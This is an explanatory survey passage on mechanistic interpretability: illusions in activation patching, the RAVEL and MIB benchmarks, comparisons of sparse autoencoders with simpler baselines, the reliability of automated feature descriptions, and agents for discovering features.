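Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a carries the information but doesn't affect the output, which equals b. Coordinate b is 0 for every input, so an input with activation (0, 0) and another with activation (2, 0) both give an output of 0.

Now we patch the second activation into the first along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patched activation is (1, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1 although b never carried the information. Patching either coordinate alone, or both together, would leave the output at 0.

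Makelov and colleagues call a direction *causally disconnected* if changing it never affects the output, and *dormant* if it could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. A feed-forward (MLP) layer can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, the layer computes 3,072 activations and maps them linearly to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

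Distributed alignment search found one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier research suggested plays no important role in this task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the effect of patching each direction.

| Patched part | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
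| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Every direction in the residual stream is connected to some later part of the model, so "disconnected" in that column means that the three attention heads most responsible for copying the name don't read the direction.

The MLP direction shows the illusion. Most of its effect disappears when the part that doesn't affect later computation is removed, and patching the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect after the same removal. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the three heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

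As a further control, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

The illusion is a bigger danger for methods that search for an effect on the output, such as distributed alignment search or Mack and Turner's method for training steering vectors. PCA, clustering and NDM don't use the output, so their search doesn't favour combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Testing in the residual stream also helps, because all information from earlier parts of the network passes through it.

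### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, and removing that part could weaken a good patch.

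Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper as their example. It turns an input x into the hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number, whose direction is (0, 0, 1), carries the input to the output. Patching along this direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of the direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the right direction.

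However, this calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as a projection requires, patching gives the full 5, but the supposedly illusory direction, halfway between the first two numbers, also passes the test. The output depends on only one direction, and every remainder points along it, so we can't use this network to tell whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves called the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden coordinates would swap the directions' roles.

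Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find anything, since they have seen rates of around 85% in other work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, and that three parts with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. The low rate is a good reason not to claim that this direction controls the answer, but it doesn't explain why the direction's partial effect depends so heavily on a component of it that the rest of the network doesn't use.

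*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) instead compares each patch with patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the MLP direction had an effect of 46.7%, while patching the whole activation had an effect of −8%, so the first patch produced an effect that the network doesn't produce by itself. Patching the residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, by 17 percentage points. Even a direction that passes the other checks can therefore have an exaggerated effect.

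Another warning sign is a patched activation unlike any natural one. In the example with a and b, b is always 0, so (1, 1) could never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. It also constructs cases where these unnatural activations trigger a hidden pathway while the output still appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

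Only some such changes are harmful, and it is hard to tell which. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by adding pathways to real models that have no effect on the benchmark's prompts. The researchers then know which interventions wrongly activate a pathway, so they can score methods for detecting those interventions.

### Changing one property and nothing else

A patch can also produce the expected change while altering attributes it should leave alone. Replacing the whole activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo would make a model place Paris in Asia, but it would also change the country and the language. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a patch changes only the intended attribute. After researchers patch the subspace for continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language.

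RAVEL averages two scores, one for changing the target property and one for leaving other properties unchanged. A patch that changed every answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. A low score on the second means the subspace also contains other properties, even if patching it always has the intended effect on the target.

RAVEL needs a model that can answer questions. Naowarat and colleagues use classifiers instead, so their framework also works for speech models and text models that don't generate answers. It has four measures:

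| Measure | Definition | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy in predicting the concept from the subspace | High |
| Leakage | Accuracy in predicting the concept from everything outside the subspace | Low |
| Purity | Error in predicting another concept from the subspace | High |
| Interference | Error in predicting another concept from everything outside the subspace | Low |

In BERT, LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, produced a gender subspace with low leakage, while logistic regression produced one with high leakage. A researcher who used only logistic regression could have concluded that gender isn't confined to any small subspace.

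They also looked for subspaces for 28 professions, and whether these overlapped with gender depended on the estimator. Removing the profession subspace found by LEACE made gender harder to predict, while removing the one found by logistic regression didn't. The result also depended on which concept was removed, because removing gender didn't make profession harder to predict with either method. A single direction for gender is unlikely to contain much information about 28 professions, so isolation is easier to achieve for small subspaces.

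Adding dimensions can improve one measure at the expense of another. As speaker subspaces in HuBERT grew from 40 to 700 dimensions, they contained more of the information about speakers but also more about speech sounds.

All the estimators in this comparison use labels, but the four measures apply to a subspace from any method if labels exist for at least two concepts. A poor result for one subspace doesn't mean that the model has no better one, so a second method is worth trying before drawing conclusions about the model.

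### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on the same problems, covering four tasks and five models. One track evaluates methods for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task, and a second evaluates methods for finding a particular variable, such as the continent a city is in. In the second track, each method must provide a new set of coordinates for the activations and a location in the model. The benchmark then patches the relevant coordinates and measures how often the output changes as it should.

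In the original results, distributed alignment search was best at finding variables, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's own coordinates. Shafran and colleagues added the mixture of factor analysers in 2026. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For each model, the first three tasks come from RAVEL, and in the fourth the variable is a pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

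| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture of factor analysers | Model's own coordinates | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, pointer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
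| Llama-3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, pointer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat sparse autoencoders in all eight comparisons and PCA in seven. It beat distributed alignment search only on continent, by small margins, and did far worse on the pointer. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the model's own coordinates in six of the eight.

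These scores depend partly on labels. PCA, sparse autoencoders and the mixture find their components without labels, but a supervised procedure called *desiderata-based masking* then uses examples with known answers to learn which components to patch. A high score therefore means that a method's components include a good set for the variable, not that anyone could have found that set without labels. On both pointer tasks, applying the mask directly to the model's own coordinates beat all three unsupervised methods.

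Small differences in score between the mixture and the other methods are also weak evidence, because Shafran and colleagues trained the mixture on the benchmark's training data, scored it on the validation data, and copied the other methods' scores from the benchmark paper.

They also tested which part of the mixture represents each variable in Gemma-2. Using only the centres of the regions hardly changed the scores for continent, language and country, but it reduced the pointer's score from 80% to 39%. The regions seem to capture facts about a city, while the pointer depends on variation within regions.

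*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that nonlinear coordinates substantially improved results in a later competition on the same benchmark. These improvements are harder to interpret than improvements from linear coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. A successful patch is therefore evidence about the network only if researchers limit how complicated the map can be.

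### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even a subspace that the model uses may be less useful than a simpler alternative. In 2025, AxBench compared methods for steering models and for detecting concepts. Prompting was best for steering, simple methods such as the difference in means were best for detection, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either.

In the same year, Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders as a basis for *sparse probing*, which trains a classifier on a few selected features. They expected this to help when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data. The autoencoders sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

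Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for sparse autoencoders in 2025. Probes on a few sparse autoencoder features generalised worse than ordinary linear probes, which detected harmful requests very well even on unfamiliar data. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

One reply is that researchers had chosen the wrong features to steer with. Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that steering with sparse autoencoders worked two to three times as well after they removed features with little effect on the output. Newer methods have also narrowed the gap. Shafran and colleagues' mixture steered better than the difference in means in most settings, although they computed that baseline from only 72 generated examples of each concept and 72 neutral ones.

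In 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued instead that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. All three negative comparisons start with a known concept, which is where labels help most. This defence is reasonable but harder to test, because nobody has a list of the unknown concepts in a model. Researchers can still test it by planting a property in the data, as Xenos and colleagues did with topic, and checking whether someone who doesn't know about the property can find it.

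## How much of the interpretation can be automated

Repeated runs can show that a subspace is stable, and patching can show that the model uses it, but someone still has to work out what it means. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of directions, too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models for much of this work and have begun to automate other steps, such as writing contrast sets and deciding which features to examine.

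### Describing a single direction

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method. A language model reads some texts that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then writes down the concept shared by the first group. A language model then marks whether other texts contain that concept, and researchers measure how well the marks match the feature's real activations.

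van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four ways of scoring this match:

- In *simulation*, the model uses the description to predict the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. If it predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0 for four tokens and the real values are 0, 4, 8 and 0, the score is 0.87.
- In *detection*, the model judges which whole texts activate the feature. The score is the area under the ROC curve.
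- In *fuzzing*, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- In *purity*, the model rates how clearly each text contains the concept, and the score is high if the texts with the highest activations are the ones that contain it.

Fuzzing tests whether a description picks out the right words as well as the right texts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a description about the tight end, a position in American football. Marking "tight end" in a text is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a text about football coaches is wrong, even though the topic is still football.

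### How stable the scores are

van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a feature keeps its score when something arbitrary changes. They used features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most tests. Their measure of reliability is the variance between features divided by the total variance. If the features' true scores have variance 0.01 and repeated measurement adds variance 0.03, the reliability is 0.25. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

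| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random sample of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description mostly has little effect on the scores, except in fuzzing, but drawing a new sample of texts changes them a lot. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would. A researcher who uses these scores to choose the ten most interpretable features for closer study is therefore choosing almost at random.

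This problem doesn't show up in averages. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. Comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal the problem either, because their wording stayed similar while their scores changed.

Some of the variation between collections may be real, because a feature for legal language would rarely activate on computer code. But the top features also differed between The Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

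Averaging over several samples can help if their errors are independent. If a single sample has a reliability of 0.18, the average of five would have a reliability of about 0.52. Averaging wouldn't help simulation or purity, where a single sample's reliability is about zero.

The type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the random sample of texts accounted for 59%. If two papers report different scores for two types of autoencoder, the difference may therefore come mainly from the texts they used. The study kept the scoring model and the layer fixed, and varying those could make the scores even less stable.

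### How descriptions fail

An automatic description can be too vague and still score well. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responded to informal French but was automatically described as "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". That description scored 0.89 out of 1 for detection, compared with 1.00 for one that mentioned French.

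Vague descriptions can score well because the inactive texts used to test them are usually random. If a feature responds only to the tight end position but its description is "sport", and 2% of random texts are about sport, the description is still right about 98% of the inactive texts. Inactive texts about other sports would be a much better test.

A description can also fit the strongest examples but not the weaker ones, which are usually far more common. Shafran and colleagues took existing descriptions, written from the strongest examples, and checked them against ordinary texts. On average, 75% of the active sparse autoencoder features had no clear connection to the text. Either the descriptions were too narrow or the features had no consistent meaning, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

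Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested whether ten features of Gemma-2-9B detected the concepts in their descriptions. For example, one feature's description was about JSON objects in programming, so they tested whether its activation separated texts about JSON from other texts. The average area under the ROC curve across the ten features was only 0.70.

A description may predict which inputs activate a feature without predicting how the feature affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) uses steering to show that descriptions written from inputs often miss this effect. It proposes describing a feature by the tokens that become more likely when the feature is strengthened, or by the tokens that score highest when the model's output matrix is applied to the feature's direction. These output-based descriptions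 predicted effects better, and combining them with input-based ones worked best on tests of both inputs and outputs. The output-based descriptions also helped find inputs for some features that had seemed never to activate.

### Describing a subspace

A subspace has no single direction along which to rank texts from weakest to strongest. On the circle of weekdays, all seven days are equally far from the centre, so sorting texts by that distance would mix the days together. A reader can instead compare the texts whose activations are closest to a given activation within the subspace with those farthest from it, as graduate students did for the mixture of factor analysers.

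The distant texts came from the same region as the neighbours. In a region about films, both groups are about films, so a reader has to find what the neighbours share and the distant texts lack, such as spies and detectives.

This gives a meaning to one point, but naming the whole subspace takes another step. If one neighbourhood is about Mondays and another about Thursdays, someone has to recognise that the subspace represents the day of the week. Shafran and colleagues did not use a language model for either step.

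A language model did judge whether existing descriptions of sparse autoencoder features fitted their texts. To check it, the students made 100 annotations of their own. The agreement was κ = 0.61, where *Cohen's κ* is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the students and the model each rejected three quarters of the descriptions, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, and κ = 0.61 would mean that they agreed on about 85%. With 100 annotations, the margin of error on κ would be nearly ±0.2. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing averages over many features, but not for trusting a single judgement. Deciding whether a description fits is also easier than writing one.

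Agreement was lower when people and GPT-5-mini labelled the mixture's columns as semantic or syntactic. GPT-5-mini still passed a statistical test for replacing human annotators, because it agreed with the other annotators more than each person did. But people agreed so little on this task that the test was easy to pass.

The people and the model could both answer that a column had no pattern, but they rarely did. This might mean that nearly all columns are meaningful, or that readers can find a pattern in almost any dozen texts. Mixing in randomly chosen groups of texts would help show which explanation is right.

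### Writing contrast sets from a description

Language models can also produce the two sets of texts for a contrast method. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this for *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. A researcher names a trait and briefly describes it. A language model then writes instructions that encourage or suppress the trait, along with questions that should bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the direction is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of answers.

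Balasubramanian and Feizi used smaller contrast sets. For each of their ten concepts, a language model wrote 25 pairs of sentences that differed as little as possible except in the concept, and they took the difference between the two sides' mean activations as the concept's direction. They compared this direction with the sparse autoencoder feature for the concept and with an *activation oracle*, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve.

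| Method | All texts without the concept | Only closely related texts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from 25 written pairs | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Activation oracle | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The second column is the more useful test, but it uses only two to eight closely related texts per concept. The direction from written pairs also steered better than the sparse autoencoder feature, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.02, though both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 2. Steering with it often produced the concept, but the text became less fluent or failed to answer the question.

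Automation saves the work of writing the pairs, but a person still chooses the concept. Automation also makes confounds easier to miss, since nobody has to read the pairs. Reading 25 pairs is worth doing and takes a few minutes.

### Agents that propose and test features

An *agent* is a language model that can run tools and use the results to choose its next step. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system with one agent to find features and another to describe them.

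The first agent starts with groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages. It records how strongly each prompt activates each sparse autoencoder feature and reduces the results with PCA. It then links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and looks for communities. Next, it runs statistical tests to find features that are more active in one group than in the others, and a language model screens these candidates.

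In the clustering benchmark, the system had to sort 10,000 prompts into 20 languages. The *adjusted Rand index* measures how well clusters match the true groups, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The silhouette score doesn't use the true groups.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour graph | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.130 | 0.078 |
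| K-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |

The graph method matched the languages best, but the silhouette score ranked the three methods in the opposite order. A researcher without language labels who relied on this score would have chosen the worst method.

The result for the graph method is also fragile. In a smaller test with 17 languages and 200 prompts for each, its index was between 0.016 and 0.031 under all 18 settings, and it returned at least 185 clusters. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop in the index to having less data, but a tenfold drop is large for a task as easy as telling languages apart.

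The statistical tests produced 8,353 candidate features for five language families, and 69 (0.8%) passed the screening. The share ranged from 0.2% for Semitic languages to 4.0% for Germanic ones. The features that passed were much more active on prompts from their own family than on random prompts, as expected, because the system had selected them for that difference.

A better check comes from a small model trained on Python code, in which earlier researchers had spent about a day identifying four important neurons by hand. The system found two of them in under two minutes. It missed a third because that neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, and the prompts were grouped by type of quotation mark. The choice of groups still limits what the system can find. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that it needs prompts with group labels, and they leave fully unsupervised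 discovery to future work.

The second agent tries to improve a feature's description. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and revises the description up to four times. Seven measures then rank the original and the revisions. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

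These percentages don't show that revision usually helps. With one original and four revisions, a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to 80%, and GPT-4o-mini's is well below it. The agent also used the same seven measures to guide its revisions. Individual cases such as the French feature do show that revision can help.

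The process is at least cheap. With GPT-4o-mini, it cost about $0.006 and took three minutes per feature, compared with $0.0002 and seven seconds for a single description. Running the process on a dictionary of 30,000 directions would cost about $180.

### An agent that retrieves similar activations

Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent doesn't use a trained dictionary. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around its token. Given a new activation, the agent works as follows:

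1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the new one and reads their texts.
2. It guesses a shared theme, such as music, and builds a direction or a small subspace from the matching activations.
3. It removes this direction or subspace from the new activation and searches again.
4. If the theme has disappeared from the results, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one. Otherwise, it tries to improve the direction or subspace.

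The agent has no access to the text that produced the new activation. In the main test, it named five concepts from the average activation of a document, which was either a summary of an American legislative bill or a short Wikipedia passage. A language model judged how many of each document's main concepts the five answers covered. The agent's coverage was 1.9 times that of a sparse autoencoder and 1.6 times that of an activation oracle.

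The researchers intervened more than the word "agent" suggests. The first collection of stored texts contained little legal writing, and the agent did badly on the bills until the researchers added legal documents. The sparse autoencoder would have needed retraining to benefit from them. In the agent's instructions, the researchers also gave examples of suitably general concepts, such as "Law and Crime" and "Education", to show what kind of answer they wanted.

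The agent was less successful at finding a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. It guessed the word or something closely related in 73% of trials, compared with 80% for the activation oracle and 51% for the sparse autoencoder. The agent needed only one search, so Balasubramanian and Feizi suspect that the oracle also succeeds largely by retrieving similar examples.

### Known and unknown concepts

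Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders by distinguishing tasks that specify a concept from tasks that require finding one. Making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge is a task of the first kind. Answering "What makes people click on a headline?" is one of the second kind. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, but the researcher didn't know beforehand which concept it would be.

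Sparse autoencoders do worse with known concepts than classifiers trained on the original activations because the autoencoder's code can lose information that those activations contain. Prompting steers well because developers train language models to follow instructions.

Other researchers conclude that supervised methods or direct prompting work better for most purposes. The evidence for this is strong when someone can name the concept, and Peng and colleagues largely accept it, though they point to some newer positive results. Researchers still disagree about how often people need to find concepts they can't name, and whether unsupervised methods are the best way to find them.

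These methods sometimes find concepts that researchers didn't expect. Bhalla and colleagues found a group of features for measurement error in scientific texts, and Voynov and Babenko found a direction that removes the background of an image. But we can't tell from a few successes how many useful concepts a method misses, or how many useless candidates someone has to examine before finding a useful one.

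The retrieval agent provides a more direct test because it had to name concepts that nobody had specified. The sparse autoencoder again did worse than the agent, even though this is the kind of task where it is supposed to have an advantage. However, the test used a general-purpose autoencoder, while earlier work trained a separate autoencoder on each of the same datasets. Summarising one document also differs from searching a whole dataset for a pattern. The agent doesn't need labelled examples either, so its success is stronger evidence against sparse dictionaries than against unsupervised discovery.

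The best alternative to an autoencoder depends on the question. A researcher who wants to learn why people click on headlines could ask a language model to read the headlines and propose reasons, so an autoencoder needs to do better than this method. For learning what a model represents internally, proposals from text are only a starting point, because the model may not use a plausible concept. The case for unsupervised methods is stronger for this second question, provided that someone tests what they find.

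### What a person still decides

| Step | What runs unaided | What a person still decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Collecting activations and searching them | Which texts, layer and tokens to use, and which topics are missing | Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent did badly on bills until they added legal texts |
| Contrast | Writing opposing prompts or sentence pairs | Which concept to study, and whether the pairs differ in anything else | Directions from 25 written pairs scored 0.89 for detection, against 0.70 for sparse autoencoder features |
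| Number of units | Merging subspaces or finding communities | Thresholds, dictionary size or block size | Huang and Hahn's method gave 5 to 9 subspaces per layer with one threshold and 10 to 19 with another |
| Extraction | The whole calculation | Which method and assumptions suit the concept | Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features recurred in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B |
| Naming | Writing and scoring descriptions of single directions | Whether a description is too vague, and what a whole subspace represents | Agreement with people was κ = 0.61 in Shafran and colleagues' check, but van der Ben and colleagues found that scores change with the sample |
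| Causal test | Patching, steering and scoring the output | Which outputs should change, which shouldn't, and which controls to run | Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a 46.7% effect in a layer whose whole activation had an effect of −8% |
| Conclusion | Ranking descriptions and flagging features with several meanings | Whether the evidence supports the claim, and whether the finding matters | Revised descriptions ranked first for 64 to 83% of features in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's tests, where chance would give 80% |
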